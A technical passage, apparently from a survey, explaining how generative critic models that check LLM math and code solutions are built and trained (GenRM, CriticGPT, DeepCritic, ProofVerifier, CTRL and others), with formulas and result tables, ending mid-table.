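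Writing out a check also gives the critic intermediate results to compare with the solution. In one MATH problem, the task is to compute √(2.5² − 0.7²) divided by 0.2. The solver replaced the root with 2.5 − 0.7 and got 9, and the classifier scored this 0.9993. The generative critic wrote down 6.25 − 0.49 = 5.76, took the root to get 2.4, and arrived at 12. Comparing its 2.4 with the solver's 1.8 makes the mistake easy to see.

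Models seem to find errors better when they have something to compare. Gemini, for example, wrote better checks when it had a reference. *GenSelect* (2025), which has reasoning models choose among candidate solutions, cites a finding that even leading models can be weak at judging a solution on its own and get better at identifying errors when they compare several.

But an intermediate result is useful only if it is right, and the critic can make mistakes in its own check. In a problem about the share of working time that a songwriter spent editing, the solver correctly converted 90 minutes to 1.5 hours when adding up the total, but then divided 90 by 7.5. The critic caught the bad division but also marked the correct addition as wrong, on the grounds that the solver should have converted the minutes first.

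A generative critic can also check the same solution several times. Its 32 written checks can use different reasoning, and averaging their results reduces the effect of an occasional mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that averaging just two checks beat a single check in which the critic always wrote its most probable next token.

But the checks are less independent than 32 human referees would be, because they all come from one model. As K grows, their average approaches the critic's typical verdict, which may be wrong. Averaging nearly removes the problem if a critic overlooks the word "each" in one check out of ten, but if it overlooks the word in six out of ten, more checks only make the wrong verdict more certain. On the line problem, many more checks would probably have left the score near 0.44.

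### Solving the problem again

The critic might just solve the problem itself and reject any solution with a different answer, without checking the reasoning.

There is good evidence that the critic writes its own reference answer when it isn't given one. Its checks often contain the heading "Expected Answer", followed by its own working. It learned to do this from training checks in which Gemini did have a reference answer.

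The clearest case is a problem about ages. The Digimon franchise is 20 years old. When it began, John was twice as old as Jim, and John is now 28. John was 8 then and Jim was 4, so Jim is now 24. The solver let x and 2x be the two ages when the franchise began, but then subtracted another 20 years from each and answered 44. The critic passed the faulty subtraction and everything that followed except the last step. It then solved the problem independently, got 24, and rejected the solution with an average score of 0.0000. The verdict was right, but the last step, which the critic blamed, follows correctly from the ones before it. Zhang and colleagues describe solving the problem independently as a useful fallback for when the step-by-step check finds nothing.

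Solving the problem again and comparing results helps with selecting answers. But if a critic did nothing else, each check would be one more attempt at the problem, and a solution's average score would be the share of those attempts that reach the same answer. Best-of-N would then return the candidate answer the critic reaches most often, which is a majority answer from a second model and requires generating a lot of text. An important test of the design is therefore whether a critic does better than using the same compute to generate more solutions.

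A critic of this kind would also accept any solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. In the rectangle problem, it would find sides of 4 cm and accept the solution despite its false step. GenRM's training did little to prevent this, because the critic was asked whether the *answer* was correct and its labels came from final answers. The filter also removed right-answer solutions from the training data if most checks found a flaw in their reasoning, so the critic had few chances to learn to reject such solutions.

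Still, a critic can sometimes check an answer without re-solving the problem. Word sorting is the paper's best example. To check whether "apple, courage, cell" is in alphabetical order, the critic confirms that the list has the right words and then compares neighbours. It can reject this answer without sorting the list, because "courage" should not come before "cell". A program wrote flawless training checks for this task, and the generative critic came close to perfect selection on it. Mathematical solutions can rarely be checked this simply.

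Gemini's failure as a judge is weaker evidence that a capable solver is not automatically a good critic. Gemini had also written the solutions, so it would often have repeated its own mistakes if it had tried to solve the problems again.

### Written checks for each step

A critic that has to judge every step separately gets less help from knowing the final answer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes the generative version of such a critic as "think" and then "judge". For step t, it writes a check z_t and then computes a score from the check and the solution so far:

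r_t = h(z_t, s_1, …, s_t)

Here s_1 to s_t are the steps, and h turns the text into a score. Training can combine two losses, one for writing a check like the reference check and another for matching the step's label. Some developers train several output formats side by side. *ScalePRM* (2025), for example, uses a bare verdict, a list of step verdicts, and step verdicts with written reasons.

ThinkPRM, the generative critic in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), was trained on synthetic checks selected with as few as 8,000 process labels, about 1% of the number in PRM800K. It judged solutions substantially better than models that were only prompted to do so, and also beat verdict-only step critics trained on orders of magnitude more process labels. Comparing label counts somewhat understates the generative critic's training data, since each of its examples also contains a written check.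 But process labels from people are the expensive part, so a method that needs far fewer of them is attractive in subjects where only experts can supply them.

The critic in *GenPRM* (2025) reasons about a step, then writes and runs a short program to test it, and uses the output in its judgment. This should work well against arithmetic errors. In the ticket problem, where the solver took 25% of 60 to be 20, one line of code returns 15. Running code doesn't help when the critic misreads the question. A critic that had overlooked "each" in the cable problem could run 10 × 0.8, get 8, and regard the wrong step as confirmed. GenPRM outperformed earlier step critics on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step, and improved further with more computation per solution, which the paper lists as a limitation.

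Later designs listed in the survey include critics that generate some of their own training material, models that both write and assess reasoning, and GM-PRM, which judges solutions to problems with images. *AgentV-RL* (2026) trains critics to work as agents and rewards them for correct verdicts. In its tests, critics chose among 128 solutions to each MATH problem. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was prompted but not trained as a critic picked a correct answer 45.2% of the time. The agentic critic built on a Llama model of the same size did so 60.6% of the time, and a smaller one built on Qwen3-4B reached 79.0%.

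The Qwen3 critic also made better use of larger pools of solutions. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 73.8% with 32 solutions to 79.0% with 128, while that of a prompted 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.0% to 51.0%. The small GSM8K critics of 2021 had also done worse with very large pools. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high school students, the Qwen3 critic's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 53.3%, a difference of only two problems out of 30.

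Step-level judging is also useful outside mathematics. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses one framework to judge both finished solutions and an agent's individual actions. Choosing among nine possible actions at each step, instead of taking the only one proposed, raised an agent's success rate from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. When the framework chose among whole solutions to AIME problems, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 90.0%.

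### A written critique with a separate score

Some critics write a critique but leave the scoring to a separate output layer. The critique c becomes part of the text that the layer reads:

s = w · h(x, y, c) + b

This is the formula for a verdict-only score, except that the hidden state h also reflects the critique. Developers can keep the ranking loss and preference data they already use for scoring models, and the score still benefits from the extra computation.

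The critique can come from a different model. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had other language models comment on a response's correctness, style and adherence to instructions, and gave these comments to the scoring model. Good critiques made the scoring model more accurate and reduced the number of human preferences it needed. But the system then depends on a second model whenever it scores a response.

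Two systems from 2024, CLoud and Critic-RM, each use one critic to write critiques and predict scores. CLoud was trained on critiques written by a much more capable model. Zhang and colleagues object that those critiques were not filtered for correctness, and they expect this to produce poor checks on reasoning problems. Critic-RM instead uses the model's own critiques, keeps those that agree with human preferences, and trains the model on critique writing and score prediction together.

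*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the critiques from both systems as largely a by-product, because the training aims to improve the score, not to produce advice that a solver could use to fix its work. The score can also contradict the critique. The separate layer computes it from a hidden state that reflects the solution as well as the critique, so a solution can get a high score even when its critique is strongly negative.

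The two designs have become less distinct. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a language model trained with a reasoning model as its critic on tasks without a checkable answer. The critic compares each response with a fixed reference response and outputs its confidence that the new response is better. It is trained on pairs of responses with the same kind of loss as a verdict-only critic. A second model, MetaRM, reduces the critic's training reward when the critic picks the better response for bad reasons. Over 200 training steps, adding MetaRM improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark tested.

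## Training on written examples and on preferences between critiques

A generative critic has to learn from example critiques, and their source affects what it learns. Critiques by people show which errors a careful reader considers important, but people are slow and miss errors. The contractors who reviewed code for CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built in 2024, took a median of about 50 minutes per critique.

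Having a stronger model write the critiques is faster, but the critic also learns that model's mistakes. Developers can show the stronger model the right answer, as in *Generative Verifiers*, or the correct label, so that it has less to work out. They can also train a critic on its own critiques after discarding those that fail some test. This removes the need for a stronger model, but the quality of the training examples then depends on the test. A third option is to edit critiques into a more useful form. *DeepCritic* (2025), for example, has a model merge a first critique with a critique of that critique.

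### Explanations for a critic that only returns a score

Training on written explanations can improve a critic that outputs only a verdict. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics*, trained a 7-billion-parameter critic called Math-Minos in two stages. It first learned to write step-by-step evaluations from 30,000 examples generated by GPT-4-turbo. It was then trained as a binary classifier, like any other verdict-only critic, so the explanations don't add to the compute needed to use it.

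GPT-4-turbo was not reliable enough to find the errors itself. Without help, it correctly judged 85.1% of the steps in GSM8K solutions but only 59.7% of those in MATH solutions. The researchers therefore included each step's known label in the prompt and asked the model only to explain it. Graduate students reviewed the results.

The critics then chose among 256 solutions to each problem:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
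|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 84.1% | 34.6% |
| Outcome labels only | 86.2% | 35.9% |
| Explanations, then outcome labels | 87.3% | 37.4% |
| Process labels only | 87.1% | 36.7% |
| Explanations, then process labels | 87.6% | 37.8% |

The explanations added between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. The largest gain amounts to seven or eight of the 500 MATH problems, so any one of these differences could be due to chance, although all four were gains. The critic trained on explanations and outcome labels also provided a slightly better reward for training a solver, which reached 83.6% on GSM8K instead of 81.8%, and 32.8% on MATH instead of 31.3%.

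A clearer benefit was that the critic needed fewer labels. After learning from the explanations, it overtook the ordinary critic with only about 60,000 labelled solutions. In their 2025 version, Gao and colleagues put the improvement in data efficiency at over 700%.

To test whether any text by GPT-4 would have helped, the researchers gave a critic the same amount of GPT-4 text in the form of worked solutions instead of evaluations. It scored 85.8% on GSM8K and 36.2% on MATH, about the same as with no extra text. Evaluations that GPT-4-turbo wrote without access to the labels didn't help on GSM8K either (85.8%). Evaluations by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model made the critic worse than having none, even though that model had access to the labels. So the critic benefited only from accurate explanations of errors.

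Some of the advantage of generative critics over verdict-only ones in *Generative Verifiers* could have come from learning from richer text. Math-Minos shows that such text can help even when the critic writes nothing at the time of use. Writing worked badly for this small critic. When Gao and colleagues skipped the second stage, used the critic's written verdicts to discard solutions and took the majority answer from the rest, accuracy on GSM8K was 84.7%, barely above the plain majority answer. The critic sometimes marked a step as wrong and then accepted the whole solution. A bare "true" or "false" also cannot rank two solutions that both pass.

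The explanations may have taught the critic to spot wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer, which outcome labels mark as correct. Among 600 such solutions, Math-Minos recognized 92% as flawed, compared with 74% for the critic trained only on outcome labels. GPT-4-turbo's explanations had contradicted the "correct" label on many of these solutions. However, all 600 came from the critics' own training data, so the rates on new solutions could be much lower.

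### Critiques written with a solution in view

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Scalable Oversight via Self-Evolving Critic*, wanted a model to become a better critic without a stronger model to learn from. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model that often approved wrong steps when it judged solutions unaided. Their method, SCRIT, works as follows:

1. Seven other models solve a large collection of problems with known answers. The researchers keep the problems that have at least one solution with the right answer and one with a wrong answer.
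2. Qwen receives one solution to judge and another, with the right answer, as a reference. It identifies the main ideas in the reference, checks the first solution step by step until it finds an error, gives a verdict and writes a corrected solution.
3. Qwen then judges the corrected solution without the reference. If it finds an error, the researchers discard the critique.
4. Qwen trains on the critiques that remain. The training examples leave out the reference, so it learns to write such critiques from the problem and the solution alone.

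About half of the 665,000 critiques passed the third step, and the researchers trained the critic on 170,000 of those, half about correct solutions and half about incorrect ones. The third step is meant to remove critiques that approve every step of a solution and then reject its final answer because it differs from the reference. (The critic in *Generative Verifiers* did much the same with the problem about John's and Jim's ages.) In a run with 10,000 examples, leaving out this filter lowered the score for finding the first error from 40.2 to 37.2.

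SCRIT helped most when the solutions were wrong. Given deliberately incorrect solutions to critique and correct, the original model reached the right answer 39.7% of the time and the trained model 50.0%. On an even mix of correct and incorrect solutions, the rate rose from 57.7% to 62.1%. On the model's own solutions, it rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%, and it fell slightly for those to MATH problems. The average score for finding the first error, a balanced F1 that also requires a successful correction, rose from 37.8 to 45.0. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, scored 58.9.

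Much of the gain came from the reference solutions. Critiques written without them, for the same problems, gave a score of 38.7 for finding errors. Tang and colleagues also had the model insert an error into a correct solution and then critique it. Critics trained on these examples got worse at correction as the data grew, apparently because the model kept inserting the same simple arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables.

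The trained critic does not need a reference, so it can run on problems that nobody has solved. But SCRIT cannot make training examples from such problems, because it needs a known answer to select a reference. Tang and colleagues describe the method as improvement without external supervision. It needs none for the critiques, but it does need known answers to the problems.

Examples also become scarce well before that point. The filter kept 91.8% of the critiques for GSM8K problems but only 27.1% of those for olympiad problems. The critic still improved on two collections of olympiad-level problems, from 25.5 to 32.5 and from 20.0 to 27.8, so some of what it learned carries over to harder mathematics. The scores are low, however, and because these problems also have known answers, this evidence does not show how the critic would treat a new kind of argument on an open problem.

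A reference solution can also be wrong. SCRIT selects references by their final answers, so it could select the rectangle solution despite its false claim about squares. The model would then learn to criticize other solutions based on a bad argument.

The mix of correct and incorrect solutions also matters. In SCRIT's smaller runs, the score for finding errors was 41.0 when three quarters of the solutions were incorrect and 38.1 when three quarters were correct. Too many incorrect solutions can also be a problem, particularly with hard proofs, where most attempts fail. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which trains language models on olympiad proofs, keeps every valid check that gave a proof full or half marks but only a sample of the checks that gave zero.

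Even when the examples are good, the training loss gives every word's log probability equal weight, so in a 200-word critique the word that identifies the wrong step counts no more than any other. The examples also include only critiques the critic should write, so the critic never learns directly that a plausible critique of its own is bad.

### CriticGPT and the planted bugs

Preference training shows the critic bad critiques as well as good ones, since each comparison includes a rejected critique. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used it to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that comments on Python code. The self-critiquing models of 2022 had learned only from written examples. CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT whose code it reviewed are now far behind current models, but OpenAI's method of collecting the comparisons is still instructive.

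Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written for real users and inserted subtle bugs. One function was supposed to make a list of n separate empty lists. A contractor changed it to repeat the same empty list n times, so adding an item to one would add it to all of them. For each bug, the contractors described the problem as if they had found it in a code review. They also ran an existing critic on the code three times, aiming for a bug that it would miss at least once.

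The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. They also rated whether each critique mentioned the bug, missed other serious problems, invented a problem or made trivial complaints. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that scored highly on it.

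Planting bugs made the rankings more reliable because it gave the contractors something definite to look for. In ordinary code, they might not be able to tell whether an obscure complaint was true or whether a critique had missed something important, so they might choose the better-written critique. Much of that code also has no serious bug. With a planted bug, contractors could check whether the critique mentioned it, and they agreed much more consistently on this than on questions about invented problems or trivial complaints. They also agreed more often on which critique was better when the code had a planted bug.

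Critics trained only on comparisons for unaltered code did much worse at catching both planted and natural bugs, as judged by GPT-4 rather than people. McAleese and colleagues suspect that inconsistent rankings produced a poor reward model.

### Bugs caught and bugs invented

On code with planted bugs, CriticGPT caught far more of them than the contractors did, and raters preferred its critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. Matching its rate of missed bugs without the special training would have taken roughly 30 times as much pretraining, by the team's rough extrapolation. On natural bugs that ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already found, the margin was smaller:

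| Comparison on natural bugs | Raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% |

These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They don't claim that the critic beats the best human reviewers. The set of natural bugs somewhat favours people, though, because a person had found each one.

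The critic also invented bugs, and it did so much more often than people. A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include a false one. OpenAI could control this balance when using the critic. A search program generated 28 critiques of each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

score + λ × number of passages criticized

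Here the score comes from the reward model, and λ sets how much length counts. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique ranks higher. With λ at 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one does. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data for a solver, because finding out would have required a separate training run for each.

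Without this search, CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs, because it had learned to leave out several kinds of error that were rare among the planted ones. Planting bugs made the comparisons more consistent but also changed which errors the critic reported.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and less often added their own. Their critiques were more thorough than those of contractors working alone and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's, even at settings where CriticGPT was equally thorough. On planted bugs, though, their critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's.

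The critic also found problems outside programming. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors did so in only 6% of cases. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, but picking out suspicious answers is itself useful to a team with limited time.

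Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference to how accurately contractors judged solutions to hard competition programming problems. The contractors saw two solutions, one of which passed all the tests, and had 20 minutes to decide which, without running the code. The researchers think the critic was at a disadvantage because it wrote only one critique per solution, while ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a passing solution to each problem.

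McAleese and colleagues also trained verdict-only models to tell whether someone had planted a bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

### Direct preference optimization in mathematics

CriticGPT needed a reward model and then a round of reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither. For a preferred critique c⁺ and a rejected critique c⁻ of the same solution, the loss is

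L = −log σ(β [log π(c⁺)/π₀(c⁺) − log π(c⁻)/π₀(c⁻)])

Here π is the probability that the critic being trained assigns to a critique, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training, σ is the sigmoid function, and β controls how strongly the difference counts. The two models are identical at the start, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the preferred critique's log probability by 6 and lowers the rejected one's by 4, the bracket is 10 and the loss falls to 0.31.

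As with Bradley-Terry scores, the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. It would be the same if both log probabilities had fallen, the better critique's by 4 and the worse one's by 14. DPO can therefore teach a critic to prefer one critique to another without making the better one more likely.

*R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied DPO to a critic that writes an analysis of each step of a mathematical solution before judging it. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the first example analyses for steps from PRM800K, and the researchers kept those whose verdicts matched the human labels. They trained a 7-billion-parameter critic on these examples, then built 269,000 preference pairs. In each pair, only the preferred analysis reached a verdict that matched the human label.

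The average balanced F1 on ProcessBench rose from 65.2 to 70.4, with no new human labels. Here is how the two kinds of accuracy changed:

| Problems | First wrong step found | Valid solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.2% → 72.0% | 92.7% → 91.7% |
| MATH | 60.3% → 71.2% | 88.2% → 83.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 48.6% → 60.2% | 77.3% → 67.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 40.1% → 55.5% | 75.5% → 65.6% |

The critic found many more errors but also rejected more valid solutions, especially on the two olympiad collections. On OlympiadBench, false rejections rose from about 23% to 32%. Part of the improvement therefore comes from rejecting solutions more readily, whether or not they are valid. The critic would be more useful when most solutions are invalid than when most are valid.

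These preference pairs don't reflect how good the critiques' reasoning is. An analysis that reached "no" for a bad reason would still rank above a careful one that made a slip at the end and said "yes". In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative in which a 72-billion-parameter model chose the better critique in each pair. They used DPO on these choices as a baseline for their own method.

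The results in mathematics were mixed. GPT-4's judgments indicated that, for four of the five critics Yu and colleagues trained, critiques led to improved solutions less often after DPO than before. When the researchers instead counted correct final answers after revision, all five critics became more helpful on GSM8K, and three of the five did on MATH. In a human evaluation across several tasks, people preferred the DPO-trained critiques to those of the untrained critic or a larger model, but the resulting revisions were about equally good. The critiques had become more thorough, but their suggestions were often vague, and some identified the wrong problem.

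Other ways of building pairs avoid some of these problems but introduce others. *Retrieval is Not Enough* (2025) trains critics on pairs in which a stronger model's critique is always preferred to a weaker model's. This takes little work, but it rewards bad critiques whenever the stronger model is wrong. For database queries, *SQLCritic* (2025) adjusts β according to how much the two critiques disagree about individual clauses. *PaperCritic* (2026) pairs reviews of scientific papers that are equal in length but differ on one chosen quality, so that the critic isn't rewarded for writing more.

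DPO isn't always worth the extra computation. *CritiCal* (2025) trained models to critique the confidence that a model expresses in its answers. Adding rejected critiques for DPO made very little difference compared with only imitating good ones.

### Supervising what a critique says

Training on written examples gives the critic complete critiques to imitate but doesn't check the ones it writes afterwards. Preference training compares the critic's own critiques with each other, often only by their verdicts. Neither method directly checks whether each stated error is real or whether the critique missed the main error.

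Models that choose the right response often give a flawed critique. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models say which of two responses to a general request was better, and compared their critiques with ones that people had written. They counted a critique as flawed if it shared too few of the person's main arguments, so some flawed critiques may have made a valid point that the person had not thought of. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose the right response, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 34%. Newer models have since replaced both.

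The same researchers found very few such mismatches when models solved mathematical problems, because a right answer is hard to reach by luck. This finding offers little reassurance about critics of mathematical solutions, which also choose between only two verdicts and so can more easily be right by luck.

Their remedy is to reward a critique for resembling a human one, provided the verdict is right. Few datasets include human critiques, however. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 60,000 pairs of responses labelled with the better one, but human critiques for only 12,000 pairs. A model learns from these critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should make. It can then write such lists for the other 48,000 pairs.

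A second model checks the critic's text against the list. If m points are correct, u are missing or incomplete, and e are misstated, the critique scores

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With three correct points, one missing and one misstated, q is 6/9, or 0.67. A misstated point adds twice as much to the denominator as a missing one. The critic's reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 + λq for a right one, where λ sets the weight of the explanation. If all its attempts at a pair are wrong, the critic revises one of them using the list, without being told the right verdict.

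*EnGRICH* allows a fairly direct comparison between ways of training. These are the average accuracies on seven tests of choosing the better response:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| DPO | 65.8% | 66.9% |
| Reward for right verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Imitating human critiques made the smaller model slightly worse, although this method had fewer training examples than the others. DPO and rewarding correct verdicts performed about equally. These tests cover general assistance, writing and other tasks, with some mathematics in the training data, so they are only indirect evidence about checking proofs. However, Li and colleagues found that EnGRICH's critiques helped other models revise their answers to MATH problems more than the baseline critiques did.

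The critiques also improved. Without the reward for covering the listed points, 26% of Gemma3-12B's right verdicts came with critiques that did not match the human reasons for them. The reward lowered that share to 17%.

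## Training by reward for right verdicts and for useful advice

When developers train a generative critic by reinforcement learning, they mostly use two kinds of reward.

The verdict reward compares the critic's verdict v with the known label ℓ:

R_verdict = 1 if v = ℓ, and 0 otherwise

The revision reward measures whether the critique is useful advice. A solver reads the critique and writes m revised solutions, and the reward is the share of them that are correct:

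R_revision = (number of correct revisions) / m

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each critique's reward with those of the critic's other critiques of the same solution:

A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation

If two of eight critiques have the right verdict, those two get an advantage A of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight verdicts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that solution.

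Both rewards can reinforce the wrong behaviour. In the ticket problem, the solver worked out 25% of 60 as 20 and concluded that the group pays £40. One critique might read "25% of 60 is 15, not 20", another "This looks wrong", and a third "The group should pay £45". All three reject the solution, so they earn the same verdict reward, even though the second could be a guess. The third would probably earn the highest revision reward, because the solver only has to copy the total.

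If the labels come from final answers, neither reward encourages a critic to object to the false step in the rectangle solution, because the solver's answer was already right. The critic earns no verdict reward for rejecting the solution, and pointing out the error doesn't raise the revision reward.

### Rewarding the number of the first wrong step

The critic in *DeepCritic* started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model whose critiques mostly repeated the solver's working and approved it. For the first, supervised stage of training, a model ten times larger wrote example critiques of solutions from PRM800K, the collection with human step labels. For each step, it wrote one critique, then a second that either checked the step differently or looked for flaws in the first critique. The researchers kept a solution only if the second critique's verdict matched the human label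 at every step, then had the larger model merge each step's two critiques into one.

The first critique approved 14% of the wrong steps in these examples, so the training data also showed the critic how to correct its own misjudgments. However, the filter is weaker than it looks because the larger model had 16 attempts at each follow-up critique, and even guessing would almost always match the label at least once.

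In the reinforcement learning stage, the critic received a reward of 1 for correctly identifying the first wrong step or the absence of one. This makes lucky guesses rarer than a plain "correct" or "incorrect" verdict would, since a ten-step solution has eleven possible verdicts. One version trained on 40,700 solutions with human labels, and another on 14,200 with automatic labels, which came from continuing each solution from every step, as in *Math-Shepherd*.

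Under the automatic labeling rule, a step counted as the first error only if every continuation from that step and from each later step failed, while more than half of the continuations from each earlier step succeeded. The researchers discarded wrong solutions that did not fit this pattern. They would have discarded the ticket solution, because two of the eight continuations from its faulty step succeeded.

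These are the resulting balanced F1 scores, which give credit for an invalid solution only if the critic finds the first wrong step:

| Training | Average of six test sets | GSM8K | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 42.9 | 25.9 |
| Supervised stage | 54.1 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Then automatic labels | 63.5 | 70.7 | 53.5 |
| Then human labels | 67.1 | 74.0 | 57.2 |

Training on about 4,500 example critiques produced the largest gain, and training by reward added another 9 to 13 points. Automatic labels gave most of the benefit of human labels with about a third as many solutions. One of the six test sets also came from PRM800K, which slightly favours the version trained with human labels.

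The reward depends only on the number at the end, so the reasoning before it can be poor. In one printed example, a solver is finding the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5. It claims that multiplying the remainders of 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ gives the remainder of 2ⁿ⁺². This rule fails for n = 0, where the product is 2 but 2² leaves a remainder of 4. The trained critic approved the rule. It then rejected the next step but said it was correct up to 2⁷, even though the step gives wrong remainders for both 2⁵ and 2⁷. A critique like this would earn the full reward if the step it rejected matched the label.

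### Rewarding a yes or no on a whole proof

Proofs are harder to label because they usually have no final answer to compare. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 20,904 labelled proofs and trained critics to accept or reject each one.

The researchers started with competition problems that came with reference solutions. These solutions supplied valid proofs but no invalid ones, so the researchers had four language models write about 15,000 more proofs. The models proved some statements from scratch, reworded reference proofs, and filled in key steps that the researchers had removed. Filling in steps produced errors that are hard to notice, such as a missing precondition. Another 4,339 proofs came from reference solutions and students' work, some of it reworded or translated. The remaining 1,489 responses were deliberately bad, such as refusals to answer.

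Three models judged the new proofs, with five verdicts on each, and the researchers kept only the proofs on which all five verdicts agreed. People then checked a sample from each combination of problem source, model and method, and the team discarded 12 of the 30 combinations. In one discarded combination, where GPT-5-mini had reworded olympiad solutions, people agreed with only 4 of 13 unanimous rejections. In the combinations that passed, people agreed with the models on 94.3% of proofs on average. The checks took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for labelling every proof by hand.

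The critic writes a long check followed by a one-word verdict, and only the verdict determines the reward. A critic that guesses is right half the time, and when it is, training reinforces the whole check, whatever the critic wrote. Early in training, the critics accepted proofs too readily. Their acceptances were also much shorter than their rejections, because a critic that accepts a proof doesn't have to locate an error.

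The effect of this depends on how training weights checks of different lengths. Yang and colleagues compared two standard choices with their own, which gives each token in check i the weight

w_i = η / (G × L_i) + (1 − η) / (L_1 + … + L_G)

Here G is the number of checks, L_i is the length of check i in tokens, and η is 0.6. Suppose there are two checks, one of 200 tokens and one of 1,800. They get these shares of the total weight:

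| Weighting | 200-token check | 1,800-token check |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for each check (η = 1) | 50% | 50% |
| Equal for each token (η = 0) | 10% | 90% |
| Balanced (η = 0.6) | 34% | 66% |

When each check has equal weight, a token in the short check counts nine times as much as one in the long check. Training therefore strongly reinforced short acceptances that happened to be right, and the checks shrank until some were almost empty, though the average reward could still look healthy. When each token had equal weight, long checks dominated, and the critic learned to pad its text with repetition. The balanced weighting kept the length stable.

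Yang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3.1 screen each check for loops, repeated phrases and verdicts with no reasoning leading to them, without judging the mathematics. The filter withheld the reward from checks it flagged. In one of these, the critic went back and forth at length between outputting "True" and "False", listed steps without examining them, and then correctly rejected the proof. The filter flagged only 0.6% to 2.0% of checks in a sampled period, but without it training often collapsed within five to ten steps of the first visible oddities.

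Training raised the 32-billion-parameter critic's accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 held-out proofs with human labels, and the 8-billion-parameter critic's from 71.6% to 76.8%. Accepting every proof would have scored 59%. The published figures imply that the smaller critic accepted about 90% of valid proofs both before and after training, while the share of invalid proofs it accepted fell from 56% to 43%. Its improvement therefore came from rejecting more invalid proofs, whereas R-PRM's critic improved after preference training partly by rejecting more of everything.

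Variety in the training proofs mattered a great deal. When the proofs were not produced in different ways, the 8-billion-parameter critic reached only 69.9%, which is worse than with no training. One reason may be that a proof's style can reveal its label, since reworded reference solutions were mostly valid and olympiad proofs with filled-in steps were mostly invalid. When Gemini 3 Pro rewrote the test proofs in the style of forums, textbooks and research articles, training improved accuracy by only 1.5 to 3.3 points, which suggests that the critic relied partly on style. However, the 32-billion-parameter critic also gained 11 to 13 points on two independent collections of proofs, so it must have learned more than the quirks of its training data.

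The trained 8-billion-parameter critic did not always give good reasons for its rejections. One flawed proof concerns a game in which players write S or O in a row of squares and the first to spell SOS wins. The critic identified that the proof never shows that the second player can set up the position she needs, but it also flagged the lack of a formal definition of "S". Some developers add rewards for the explanation. For instance, *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a code critic to predict failures and identify their type.

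### Rewarding advice that works

Programs suit the revision reward because tests can decide whether a revision works. CTRL, the method in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trains a critic to maximize

J = E[R(y′)]

Here y′ is the revised program, R(y′) is 1 if it passes all its tests and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over problems, first attempts, critiques and revisions. The solver, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, stays fixed. The critic starts from the same model.

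In the supervised stage, the model wrote critiques using test results, such as the error message from a failed test. The critic then learned to write these critiques without seeing the results. In the reinforcement learning stage, the critic's rewards depended only on the solver's revisions. The researchers first tried predicting these rewards with a value function, but its estimates were too noisy, so they used GRPO.

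On CodeContests, a collection of difficult programming problems, the results were as follows. All figures are shares of the whole set:

| Critic | Programs that pass | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
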